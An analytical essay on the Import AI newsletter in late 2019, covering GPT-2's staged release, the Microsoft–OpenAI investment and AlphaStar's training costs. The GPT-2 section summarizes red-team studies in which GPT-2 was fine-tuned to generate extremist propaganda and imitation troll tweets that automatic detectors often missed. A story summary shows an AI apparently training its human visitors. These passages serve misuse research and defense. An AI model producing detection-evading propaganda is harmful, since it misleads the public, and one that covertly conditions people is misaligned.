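# Import AI, July to December 2019: GPT-2, the Microsoft–OpenAI deal and the case for measuring AI

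## The newsletter and its author in late 2019

*Import AI* is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research and the politics around it, written by Jack Clark. In 2019 Clark was also policy director of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that had built the language model GPT-2. In the second half of that year, people disputed how OpenAI should release GPT-2, what a $1 billion investment from Microsoft would do to the company, and whether governments should measure the progress of AI themselves. Clark had a professional stake in all three disputes. His newsletter is a well-informed weekly record of much of what happened in AI in those months, but he took part in some of the events it covers.

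Clark came to AI from journalism. He covered distributed systems, the software that ties many computers together, for The Register, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. He says on the newsletter's introductory page that he was the world's only reporter on either beat. A short biography from his OpenAI years, on the site of the technical publisher O'Reilly, also lists BusinessWeek. He has since co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has kept the newsletter going. *Import AI 402* (2025) came out in March of that year. The newsletter was entirely free in 2019, but paying subscribers now get some essays early.

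Clark's interest in policy predates most of the events below. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, recorded with two OpenAI colleagues, he said the growing recognition that AI is "a political technology that has political effects" was very significant. He cited employees of Google, Microsoft and Amazon who had objected to their companies' work on drones and facial recognition.

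Researchers and policy staff both read the newsletter, and some of its items reflect these audiences. In issue 166, Clark passed on a call for doctoral students to apply for a fellowship on the long-term effects of AI. In issue 157, he mentioned a lecture he occasionally gave to congressional staff in Washington, which he described as a condensed version of the newsletter's main concerns. The newsletter's own blurb, reproduced on the web page *Newsletters*, gives a readership of more than ten thousand experts. That blurb dates from Clark's time at Anthropic, so the 2019 figure may well have been lower.

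Clark published 26 issues in the second half of 2019, one every Monday from *Import AI 153* on 1 July to *Import AI 178* on 23 December. He then skipped a week and published *Import AI 179* on 6 January 2020.

### What the newsletter covered

Most items summarize a new paper, and many of those papers introduce a dataset. In issue 157, Clark described WINOGRANDE, a set of about 44,000 short puzzles in which a computer must work out what a pronoun refers to. The older test it extends had only 273. Other datasets provided machine learning researchers with examples of neglected scripts. Issue 160 covered one for which 65 volunteers drew 70,000 numerals in Kannada, a language of southern India.

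Robots, drones and surveillance fill much of the rest, and Clark tended to treat them as one subject. In issue 153, he commented on a crowd-counting system that general advances in image recognition pass almost directly into tools for watching people. Four weeks later, he wrote "I'm afraid of drones" above a summary of an object-recognition model that Beijing researchers had shrunk by about 92% to run on a drone's small chip. He worried about what malicious users would do once drones could steer themselves. Whenever he met policymakers, he told them that the remedy was public funding for measuring and forecasting what AI can do.

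The phrase "the industrialization of AI" recurs across the issues. Clark meant a shift from craft research, where each laboratory builds its own tools by hand, to a standardized industry that needs a great deal of capital. He saw signs of this shift even in surprisingly small things. In *Import AI 171* he cited a catalog of common programming faults in AI systems, because an industry has to be able to describe and repeat its own processes.

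Language models were the newsletter's other constant subject. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). During training it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over an enormous number of passages, the model picks up grammar, style and many facts, since all of them help with prediction. To write, the model takes an opening text, chooses a likely next word, adds it, and repeats the process with the longer text. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, works this way and learned from web pages. It came in several sizes, and in *Import AI 176* Clark listed a medium version with 345 million parameters, a large one with about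 775 million and the largest with 1.5 billion. Anyone who had a copy could also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of texts to fit it to one task or style.

Clark used GPT-2 to help write the short story in issue 176. He had it generate many possible continuations, chose one, wrote around it and went back for more. He compared the model to a pad of post-it notes and estimated that it had written 10 to 15% of the text. The same issue has an item on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 generates the story in response to what the player types. Clark found the game compelling but "still a bit brittle".

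Companies were also putting language models to commercial use in these months. Google had published its language model BERT in October 2018, and a year later it expected BERT to affect about one search in ten, as Clark noted in issue 170. In issue 172, he reported that Microsoft was building an auto-complete tool for programmers based on ideas from models like GPT-2. Tests were also becoming too easy for the models. In August a Facebook model scored 84.6 on SuperGLUE, compared with a human baseline of 89.8. Researchers had published SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, that same year as a harder replacement for an earlier set.

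### One issue, part by part

Issue 161, from 26 August, has every part of the newsletter's format, but many issues lacked one or more. Issue 156 had neither a policy section nor an OpenAI section, 170 had no policy section, and 171 had nothing under the OpenAI heading.

It opens with Clark's summaries, one of which covers a dataset from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Clark reports that it contains 1,000 recordings of about 20 seconds each, from five cameras and five laser sensors, with 12 million three-dimensional boxes drawn around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. He then gives his interpretation in a paragraph labeled "Why this matters". He reasons that Waymo would be unlikely to give away anything it thought decisive, so the advantage in self-driving cars probably lies in how much computing power a company can apply to its data. Clark calls this "my intuition"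 and offers no evidence for it beyond the release itself. The fixed label helps readers separate the facts about the dataset from his guess.

In another summary, Clark disagreed with researchers from two Israeli universities who had built a system that swaps one person's face for another's in video without being trained on either face. They argued that such technology should be published because publication would speed up work on detection and compel lawmakers to act. Clark accepted the point about detection but doubted the one about lawmakers. Without a plan to brief policymakers, he wrote, publication would probably just take them by surprise. His objection was reasonable, and to be expected from someone whose job was briefing policymakers.

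In the next section, "OpenAI Bits & Pieces," Clark switches to "we." "We've released the 774M parameter model," he writes of GPT-2, adding that OpenAI had published a report on its staged release (smallest version first, with study of misuse between releases) and a template legal agreement for organizations that want to share large models privately. A second item presents an OpenAI method for scoring how well an image classifier withstands kinds of attack that were not used in its training. Neither item has a "Why this matters" paragraph.

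Matthew van der Merwe, a contributor, wrote the "AI Policy" section. Clark edited it lightly and promised "all credit to Matthew, all blame to me". In issue 161 van der Merwe drew lessons from the Industrial Revolution for workers whom AI might displace. He reported that Victorian Britain made serious efforts to retrain displaced workers, and that these failed more because of bad execution and bad evidence than indifference. The last section was "Tech Tales", a piece of science fiction by Clark. In one story, two visitors arrive at a complex where an AI trains pigs, pigeons and chickens to move in formation, and by the end they suspect that it has begun training them. A line at the end lists the story's sources, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), zoos and Skinner machines.

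### An insider's disclosures

Clark never hid that he worked at OpenAI, but he disclosed his interest in different ways and not in every item. In issue 169 he put "where I work" in brackets after OpenAI's name in a note on the company's work with a robot hand. In 170 he used "we" for OpenAI, writing "We chose not to release all the versions of GPT-2 initially". In 171 he added to van der Merwe's recommendation of another newsletter that he had a tie to its publisher, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Issue 174 includes a remark that OpenAI had itself used model cards, short documents that set out what a model is for and where it fails. The fullest disclosure came in 178, where Clark told readers that he sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford-backed annual report on AI, and had spent part of the year working on it.

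Other items did not state the connection outright. Van der Merwe's policy section in issue 155 summarized a paper on why competing AI companies may underinvest in safety. The paper came from OpenAI, but the only sign of this was a link to the company's blog at the end of the item. In issue 159, Clark called a training algorithm "OpenAI-developed" and a de facto standard in its field without mentioning that OpenAI employed him. Five weeks after the disclaimer about CSET, the policy section in issue 176 relied on a CSET estimate of Chinese spending on AI research without repeating the disclaimer. None of these items looks distorted, but a reader who saw only one of them would have lacked relevant information.

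The case for an insider's newsletter is that AI research in 2019 was hard to judge from outside, and that someone who worked beside researchers could see what a paper had left out. Issue 176 has an example. New York University researchers had tested language models on 67,000 pairs of sentences and found that GPT-2 did best, though it scored 8 percentage points below humans. Clark pointed out that they had used only the medium version, so a larger one might do better. His correction was fair, but it favored his employer's product, and a careful outsider could also have made it because the model sizes were public by then.

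His criticism of other groups is better evidence for the insider. In issue 178 he criticized a paper in which researchers claimed to detect deceptive people from their walk with 93.4% accuracy. The data came from 88 participants who had been asked to walk around a campus naturally or deceptively, and Clark called the accuracy figure an illusion. He had already raised the paper on Twitter, and before the issue went out the researchers posted a new version with a longer discussion of its limits. Clark reported the revision and gave them credit for it.

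He did not treat OpenAI this way, and here the objection that he was an insider is strong. In August he questioned the face-swapping researchers' decision to publish, but on the same page he reported OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 as an announcement. In December he cited fake Facebook accounts with AI-generated profile pictures when he questioned how openly the chip company NVIDIA had released the image generator that probably made the pictures. From July to the end of August he printed no item on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. One can hardly blame a policy director for not reviewing his own company in public, and he did link to outside journalism about it. Van der Merwe's section could have filled the gap, but Clark edited it, and in issue 167 he inserted a note there to point readers to OpenAI's research. *Import AI* is therefore useful for its judgment of other laboratories. Its coverage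 of OpenAI is good evidence of how the company explained itself, but any verdict on the company has to rest on other sources.

### Main events, July to December 2019

- **22 July:** Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.
- **29 July:** Clark set out in issue 157 his case for public spending on the measurement of AI.
- **20 August:** OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Clark covered it in issue 161, six days later.
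- **Early October:** The US Commerce Department restricted American trade with 28 Chinese organizations, several of them AI companies (issue 168).
- **30 October:** *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Issues 170 to 176 have no item of their own on it.
- **4 November:** Issue 171 covered a call from two Stanford directors for $12 billion a year in US government spending on AI, and a set of AI ethics principles from a Pentagon advisory board.
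- **5 November:** OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, again without an item of its own in those issues.
- **23 December:** Clark presented the AI Index's 2019 report in issue 178, the last of the year.

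## GPT-2: release in stages, at once or not at all

Releasing a language model means publishing its weights, the file that holds its trained parameters. Anyone can then copy the file and run the model on their own machine, and the developer can't take it back. In February 2019 OpenAI had to decide how much of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, to publish. It published everything except the training data, in four steps over nine months.

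### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a post that Clark co-wrote. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. The company conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but argued that holding back would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It did not yet have a schedule for releasing more, but promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

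The schedule came in May, when OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version and gave its policy the name "staged release". It judged this model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many groups could already train something as good. It shared the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security. It also published samples of text from all four versions, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that people could work on detecting the output of models they did not have. (OpenAI's early documents give the sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the models are the same.)

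On 20 August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had monitored for malicious use and found no attempts, while developers were using the smaller versions for code completion, grammar help and medical question answering. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company concluded from this evidence that a further release would do more good than harm.

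OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, as Synced reported that day in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI gave three main reasons: readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the August version, there was still no strong evidence of misuse, and the weights would help people who build detectors. Although other organizations had released larger models since August, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have "a test case of a full staged release process".

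### The case for each policy

The demonstration was arguably the purpose from the start. If harm grows with a model's ability, a small version provides evidence about the next one before anyone takes an irreversible step, and researchers who practice on a fairly harmless model will be better prepared for a dangerous one. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling high-stakes research if it ever built artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI was creating its own because none existed.

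In issue 170, a week before the full release, Clark called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", meaning one that promotes a new standard of conduct and hopes others will adopt it. He drew on an article on the website Lawfare by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, about how OpenAI's publication norms might spread to the rest of the field. Crootof granted that people only ever partly comply with norms, but she thought it would be a real advance if researchers made a habit of imagining the worst uses of their work before publishing it. Clark did not mention that Crootof had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February announcement, which thanks her by name.

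Some critics thought OpenAI should have released everything at once, and a few dismissed the whole exercise as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an item from the education company deeplearning.ai, reported that the decision "rankled many in the AI community" because nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details.

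The better argument for immediate release came from people working on defenses. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington had built Grover, a GPT-2-style model that writes news articles, and they argued that publishing a strong generator helps people catch its output. Anyone with a copy of the generator can calculate the probability of each word in a suspicious text, and machine-written text tends to use words to which the model gives a high probability. The copy can also produce as many training examples for a detector as needed. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, applied the argument to GPT-2 and said that withholding it slowed countermeasures more than replication. Clark had accepted a similar point about detection in August, when he discussed the face-swapping paper.

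Keeping the model back indefinitely was OpenAI's own position in February, or close to it. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, published a chatbot based on GPT-2 but decided not to release its large version. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who had worked on a replication, made the same decision, as Irene Solaiman, Clark and colleagues recorded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode. The case for this policy is that a staged release still ends in a release. Partners with private access can study bias and misuse, and published samples can help build detectors, without anyone giving up control of the weights. Some of OpenAI's own evidence supported this policy. Its August post, which also announced the release of a model, said the findings on how convincing people found synthetic text made it "generally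 more cautious about releasing language models".

Withholding a model indefinitely works only if everyone else with the skill and computers to build it withholds it too. In written testimony to the House intelligence committee in June 2019, Clark described the technology behind deepfakes as affordable for a solo developer and closely tied to systems that the wider economy relies on. If the same was true of language models, OpenAI could delay the arrival of a model like GPT-2 but could not prevent it.

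### What the delay bought

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Nine days later MIT Technology Review quoted Cohen, who had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model with Aaron Gokaslan, also of Brown, and put it online. Neither had a background in language modeling. OpenAI's policy therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 from the general public for about six months. For roughly the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its own model, people could already download a close copy.

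Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, concluded that the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. This seems right for the autumn but too harsh for the spring. More than five groups had replicated the model by August, and as far as OpenAI knew, none had published it at full size. It is unclear how much OpenAI's example influenced them. OpenAI noted that its conversations with these groups touched on proprietary systems, which firms have commercial reasons to keep private.

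The value of the six months depends on what people did with them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, describes OpenAI as hoping to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did use some of the time. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detection still works after fine-tuning.

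The samples that OpenAI published in May partly address Cohen's complaint about countermeasures, since detection researchers could train on text from the unreleased models. But the researchers could not fine-tune the full model themselves or change the method for selecting each word, both of which affect how easily a detector catches the output. OpenAI also selected its own partners, and the Stanford researchers warned that outside auditors in such arrangements may appear to risk losing early access if they publish unflattering results. They proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access.

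### Looking for misuse

OpenAI watched for misuse throughout the nine months. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who cannot reliably recognize machine-written text will also miss much of its misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, the smaller models had been public for months, and a full-size copy since August. If GPT-2 had been as useful to spammers as OpenAI feared in February, somebody would probably have at least posted a guide.

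To test what a motivated group could do with GPT-2, the Middlebury team fine-tuned it on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models generated propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on the output, though the team thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating text by machine. The study shows that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that they would want to, given that they can also write propaganda by hand. OpenAI reported no group that had tried.

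Clark (2019), in *Import AI 173*, summarized a similar experiment that the security company FireEye ran for defensive purposes. Its researchers collected millions of tweets attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a propaganda operation, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them until it could write in the same style. They then trained the model to tell synthetic tweets from real ones, with some success. The project supports both sides, because it is the kind of defensive work that the Grover team hoped open models would make possible, but the researchers also wrote that it reinforced the worry about malicious use.

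### Could anyone spot the text?

The Cornell researchers showed people text from different versions of GPT-2 and gave each version a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasonably took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. But the 774-million model, public since August, already had more than three quarters of the full model's gain in credibility over the 355-million model.

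In an earlier Cornell survey, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person generated the samples and periodically picked some to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the model alone would probably have done worse. Both surveys asked whether readers found the text credible, not whether they could tell that a machine wrote it.

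OpenAI also built an automatic detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the kind of web pages on which GPT-2 had trained. The detector was right about 95% of the time. OpenAI said this was too low to rely on the detector alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and metadata (such as which account sent a post and when). It also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and expected this trend to continue.

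In issue 173, Clark argued that deepfake detectors were not nearly accurate enough for a social media platform to rely on. Twitter had asked the public how it should treat synthetic media, and was considering warning labels, links to news coverage, and removal where a fake could threaten someone's safety. If detection were almost perfect, Clark wrote, most companies would take suspicious posts down first and hear appeals later. But he thought the best detectors were probably "operating in the mid-90%", so a platform that relied on them would remove too many genuine posts and irritate its users. He expected platforms to carry a mixture of real and fake material for some years.

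A worked case shows how bad the problem is. Suppose that people publish a million posts, that 1% of them are synthetic, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. There are 10,000 synthetic posts, and the detector flags 9,500 of them. There are also 990,000 genuine posts, and it wrongly flags 5% of these, or 49,500. Of the 59,000 posts it flags, only about one in six is synthetic. In general, if a share *p* of posts is synthetic and the detector has accuracy *a*, the share of flags that are correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). With *p* at 1%, higher accuracy changes the result as follows:

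| Detector accuracy | Synthetic posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

Even at 99% accuracy, half the flags are wrong. This is why OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. Wrong flags matter less when a flag only sends a post to a human reviewer, which is roughly how OpenAI suggested using its detector.

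Companies were also trying to get better at detecting fake videos. In issue 170 Clark covered the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition set up by Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body. Facebook released about 5,000 original and altered videos of people who had agreed to the use of their faces. Researchers had to register to get the data, since it could also help someone build fakes that evade detection. Clark approved, writing that slight hurdles like this can do a lot to reduce bad behavior, and his case for staged release rests on much the same belief.

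### Whether the norm spread

Several groups followed OpenAI's example in 2019. The Grover team argued for release but at first withheld its largest versions, and OpenAI counted it among those that had explicitly adopted a similar approach. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This kind of restraint is fragile, because if each group releases whatever its peers have already released, the first one to go further raises the limit for everyone.

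By August Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. By the end of September the blogger Max Woolf was testing whether CTRL, a language model from the software company Salesforce, could write the fake news that OpenAI had worried about. The norm seems to have held for a few months among organizations that were already talking to each other, but two people at Brown who disagreed with it did not follow it. The discussion lasted longer. The Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, started a project on responsible publication, and its research director, Peter Eckersley, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

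Readers of *Import AI* got only part of this story. Clark's item on the August release in issue 161 had two sentences and some links. In issue 170, just before the last stage, he explained the reasoning behind staged release as part of a discussion of norms. Issue 171 came out the day before the full release, and no issue from then through 176 has an item on it. Issue 176 mentions the full model only in an item on AI Dungeon, which used it. It is a pity that Clark, who had promoted the experiment to his readers, did not tell them in those weeks how it had turned out, especially as the credibility scores and the Middlebury study were among the more interesting results of the year.

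### Release after GPT-2

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and in 2020 offered access through an interface, or API. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received a continuation. This lets a developer watch how people use a model and cut off those who abuse it, which nobody could do with GPT-2 after its release. It also means outside researchers need the company's permission to use the model, so the earlier complaint about replication applies more strongly.

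Staged release continued elsewhere, with mixed results. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman noted that some people still recommended it and described the 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, first let people use the model on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

OpenAI resumed publishing language model weights in August 2025 with GPT OSS. The notes to podcast episode *#219* describe these as OpenAI's first open-source models since 2019.

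## Microsoft's investment, AlphaStar and the price of research

On 22 July 2019, between the May and August releases of GPT-2, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system that could master more fields than any one human. It had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computers this required. Critics feared that the investment would cost OpenAI its openness and independence.

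### The terms

In a post by its chairman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies would also develop new supercomputing technology together for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. To cover its costs, OpenAI planned to license some of the technology it produced on the way to AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. OpenAI decided against the more obvious option of building a product because that "would mean changing our focus".

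In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure and that both companies would follow shared principles on ethics and trust. Neither announcement included a payment schedule. Since OpenAI had to buy its computing from Azure, much of the billion would presumably return to Microsoft as cloud revenue. Microsoft could easily afford the rest. It had more than $100 billion in cash, according to Bass (2019) in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*.

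### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of at least $1 billion from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others. By 2019 it expected to need billions for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In March it therefore set up a "capped-profit" company that could take investment, as OpenAI (2019) explained in the post *OpenAI LP*. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed multiple of their stake, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

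If someone invests *I* with returns capped at *m* times that amount, and the stake earns *R*, the investor keeps the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit gets the rest. For the first round of investors *m* was 100, so, as TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. With the same cap, Microsoft could have taken $100 billion before the nonprofit received anything from its stake.

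OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds, but it negotiated them with each investor, and neither July announcement disclosed Microsoft's. How much the cap protected the nonprofit's share depended almost entirely on its size, which the public did not know. According to an online forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits. At nine times its investment, Microsoft's limit would have been $9 billion.

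The rules on control were clearer. The nonprofit's board ran the company, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns. These protections were unusually strong on paper. Their weakness was that OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes", and its need for capital was likely to change.

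### Microsoft's reasons

In the press release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of democratizing AI while keeping safety "front and center". Almost six weeks earlier, he and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had discussed OpenAI by email in different terms (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates because he was very worried about Google. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2024).

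Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure from that work to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. For example, Microsoft had the template for the large version of Google's BERT, which had 340 million parameters, but took about six months to train it because its infrastructure was not up to the task. Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones. Google Search had just jumped by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

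Nadella copied in his finance chief, Amy Hood, and replied that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. This suggests that Microsoft was buying a demanding customer as well as a share of future profits. Scott's email is also good evidence for OpenAI's view of costs, because he had no reason to exaggerate Microsoft's difficulties to his own boss. But Microsoft lacked experience and suitable machines rather than money.

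Scott's wish to catch up with Google adds to a pressure that OpenAI's own research had identified as a risk to safety. A week before the announcement, in issue 155 of Clark's newsletter, Matthew van der Merwe summarized the OpenAI paper on why competing companies may neglect safety. The more a company expects to gain from making a breakthrough first, the more it loses by spending time on safety. OpenAI had promised in March that it would merge with an organization that shared its values, even at the expense of its investors, to avoid a race. That promise covers an extreme case, and everyday commercial pressure would probably never trigger it.

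### Independence, safety and access

To support its case for capital, OpenAI listed one advance for each year since 2012, from image recognition to writing, and credited them all to neural networks combined with growing computing power. If the pattern continued, a laboratory without money would soon be studying outdated systems. OpenAI had argued in its 2018 charter that falling behind would also make it less useful for safety, because advocacy on safety and policy alone would not be enough.

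This argument has some merit, since nobody can test safeguards on a model they cannot get. But the universities that examined GPT-2 for bias and misuse needed access to the model, not their own supercomputer. The argument is a good reason for somebody careful to work at the frontier, but a weaker one for OpenAI to do so with Microsoft's money.

Critics had already objected to the new structure in March, when TechCrunch reported worries that it would leave OpenAI no different from other AI startups. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) recalled writing about the change the next day but not sharing it widely, partly because "lots of people were yelling". When Microsoft invested, Bass called the deal "an about-face of sorts" because some people in AI had valued OpenAI as a counterweight to the big technology companies.

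The critics could make their case without assuming bad faith. An investor who is also the only supplier of computers has leverage even without a seat on the board, and a laboratory that hopes to license its models has a reason to stop publishing them. One could reply that the need for revenue pulls a company toward narrow, useful products and away from AGI, which people who fear AGI should welcome. I doubt this helps much, because the revenue also pays for the AGI research.

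In an essay Clark summarized in issue 173, Jameson Toole argued that large models are too expensive for most people outside the big laboratories to train and too big to run on phones and other small devices. Toole proposed more efficient designs and three ways of shrinking a finished model: training a small model to imitate it (distillation), removing parts that contribute little (pruning) and storing its parameters less precisely (quantization). Clark agreed that access would be a challenge and suggested cloud services or smaller versions of the models, but he expected models to keep growing for some years.

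Shrinking a model makes it cheaper to run, but someone still has to pay to train the large one first. Small groups gain more from access to a finished model. In issue 172, Clark described a team from Microsoft, Uber and two universities that used a pretrained network to identify animals in wildlife photographs. It reached about 91% accuracy with 99.5% less data than the team's earlier system, which had scored 93 to 95% at best. High training costs therefore hurt small research groups most when a model's owner keeps it private. This makes Toole's objection stronger if the critics were right about openness.

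### AlphaStar: computing power or method?

AlphaStar, one of the game-playing projects that Scott had underrated, was the best test case of those months. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built it to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while most of the opponent's moves stay hidden. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, October 2019).

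They first trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded games between people to predict each player's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. This imitation alone produced a program better than about 84% of active players.

The network then improved by playing against other programs. In ordinary self-play, a program can learn to beat its latest opponent but forget how to beat an earlier one, and so cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. To prevent this, DeepMind built a league that kept old versions as opponents. It had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine "exploiters". The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then had to fix.

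AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialized AI processors. Together they used 384 processors at once, for a total of nearly 17,000 processor-days, not counting the machines that ran the games.

AlphaStar's training method clearly mattered. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the human data in smaller tests, and the exploiters made the main agents harder to beat. But the method also took a lot of computing power, since nine of the 12 agents existed mainly as sparring partners. A university could have copied the imitation stage at modest cost but would have struggled to pay for the league, which took AlphaStar from good amateur to Grandmaster.

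Some players doubted that the contest was fair. In January 2019 an earlier version had beaten two professionals in ten straight games, but it could see everything visible on the map without moving a camera, and it sometimes acted in bursts that no human could match. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use a camera. For the later online games DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Dario Wünsch, one of the two professionals, advised on the limits and thought the result felt fair. Others replied that limiting its speed did not make the games quite equal, because a program never misclicks and people waste many of their actions. Opponents also did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, because DeepMind wanted them to play normally, so they could not prepare for it. A professional who could have studied the program might have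 found more weaknesses in it. These objections weaken the comparison with humans more than they affect the argument about cost.

Other work from the period suggests that extra computing power was rarely enough by itself. In *Import AI 156*, Clark reported on a Google study of translation among 103 languages, in which the deeper of two models with 1.3 billion parameters did better. In issue 174, he covered DeepMind's MuZero, which matched an earlier program at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. He credited this to a new design.

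### "Demands capital"

In issue 171, Clark reported that Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who ran Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, wanted the US government to spend $12 billion a year on AI for at least a decade. They proposed $7 billion for research, $3 billion for education and $2 billion for young companies. The government was then budgeting about $1 billion a year for AI outside defense. Clark backed a large increase, arguing that the industrialization of AI "demands capital" just as industrialization did in the 18th and 19th centuries.

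AlphaStar and Scott's email both support him on the cost of leading research. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not settle who should pay for it, but the spending figures favor OpenAI's case. One investment by Microsoft was about as large as a year of federal non-defense spending on AI, so in 2019 OpenAI had no obvious public alternative. The Stanford plan might have created one. It would also have helped the researchers Toole was worried about, if enough of the $7 billion went on computers they could share.

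Clark's thesis was also convenient for his employer. If AI research inevitably needs industrial-scale funding, a laboratory that takes $1 billion from Microsoft is being realistic rather than giving in. He did not mention this in issue 171, although he disclosed his tie to CSET there.

### How the newsletter treated Microsoft

Issue 156 came out on the day of the announcement, so Clark could hardly have covered it there. Issue 157, a week later, has no item on the deal and no section of OpenAI news. Yet the themes Clark listed there for his congressional lectures included AI's relationship to computing power and the future of "2019-era capitalism". The deal would have illustrated both well. In issue 158 he predicted that organizations with a lot of computing power would compete to train ever larger models, again without mentioning that his employer had just raised $1 billion to do so.

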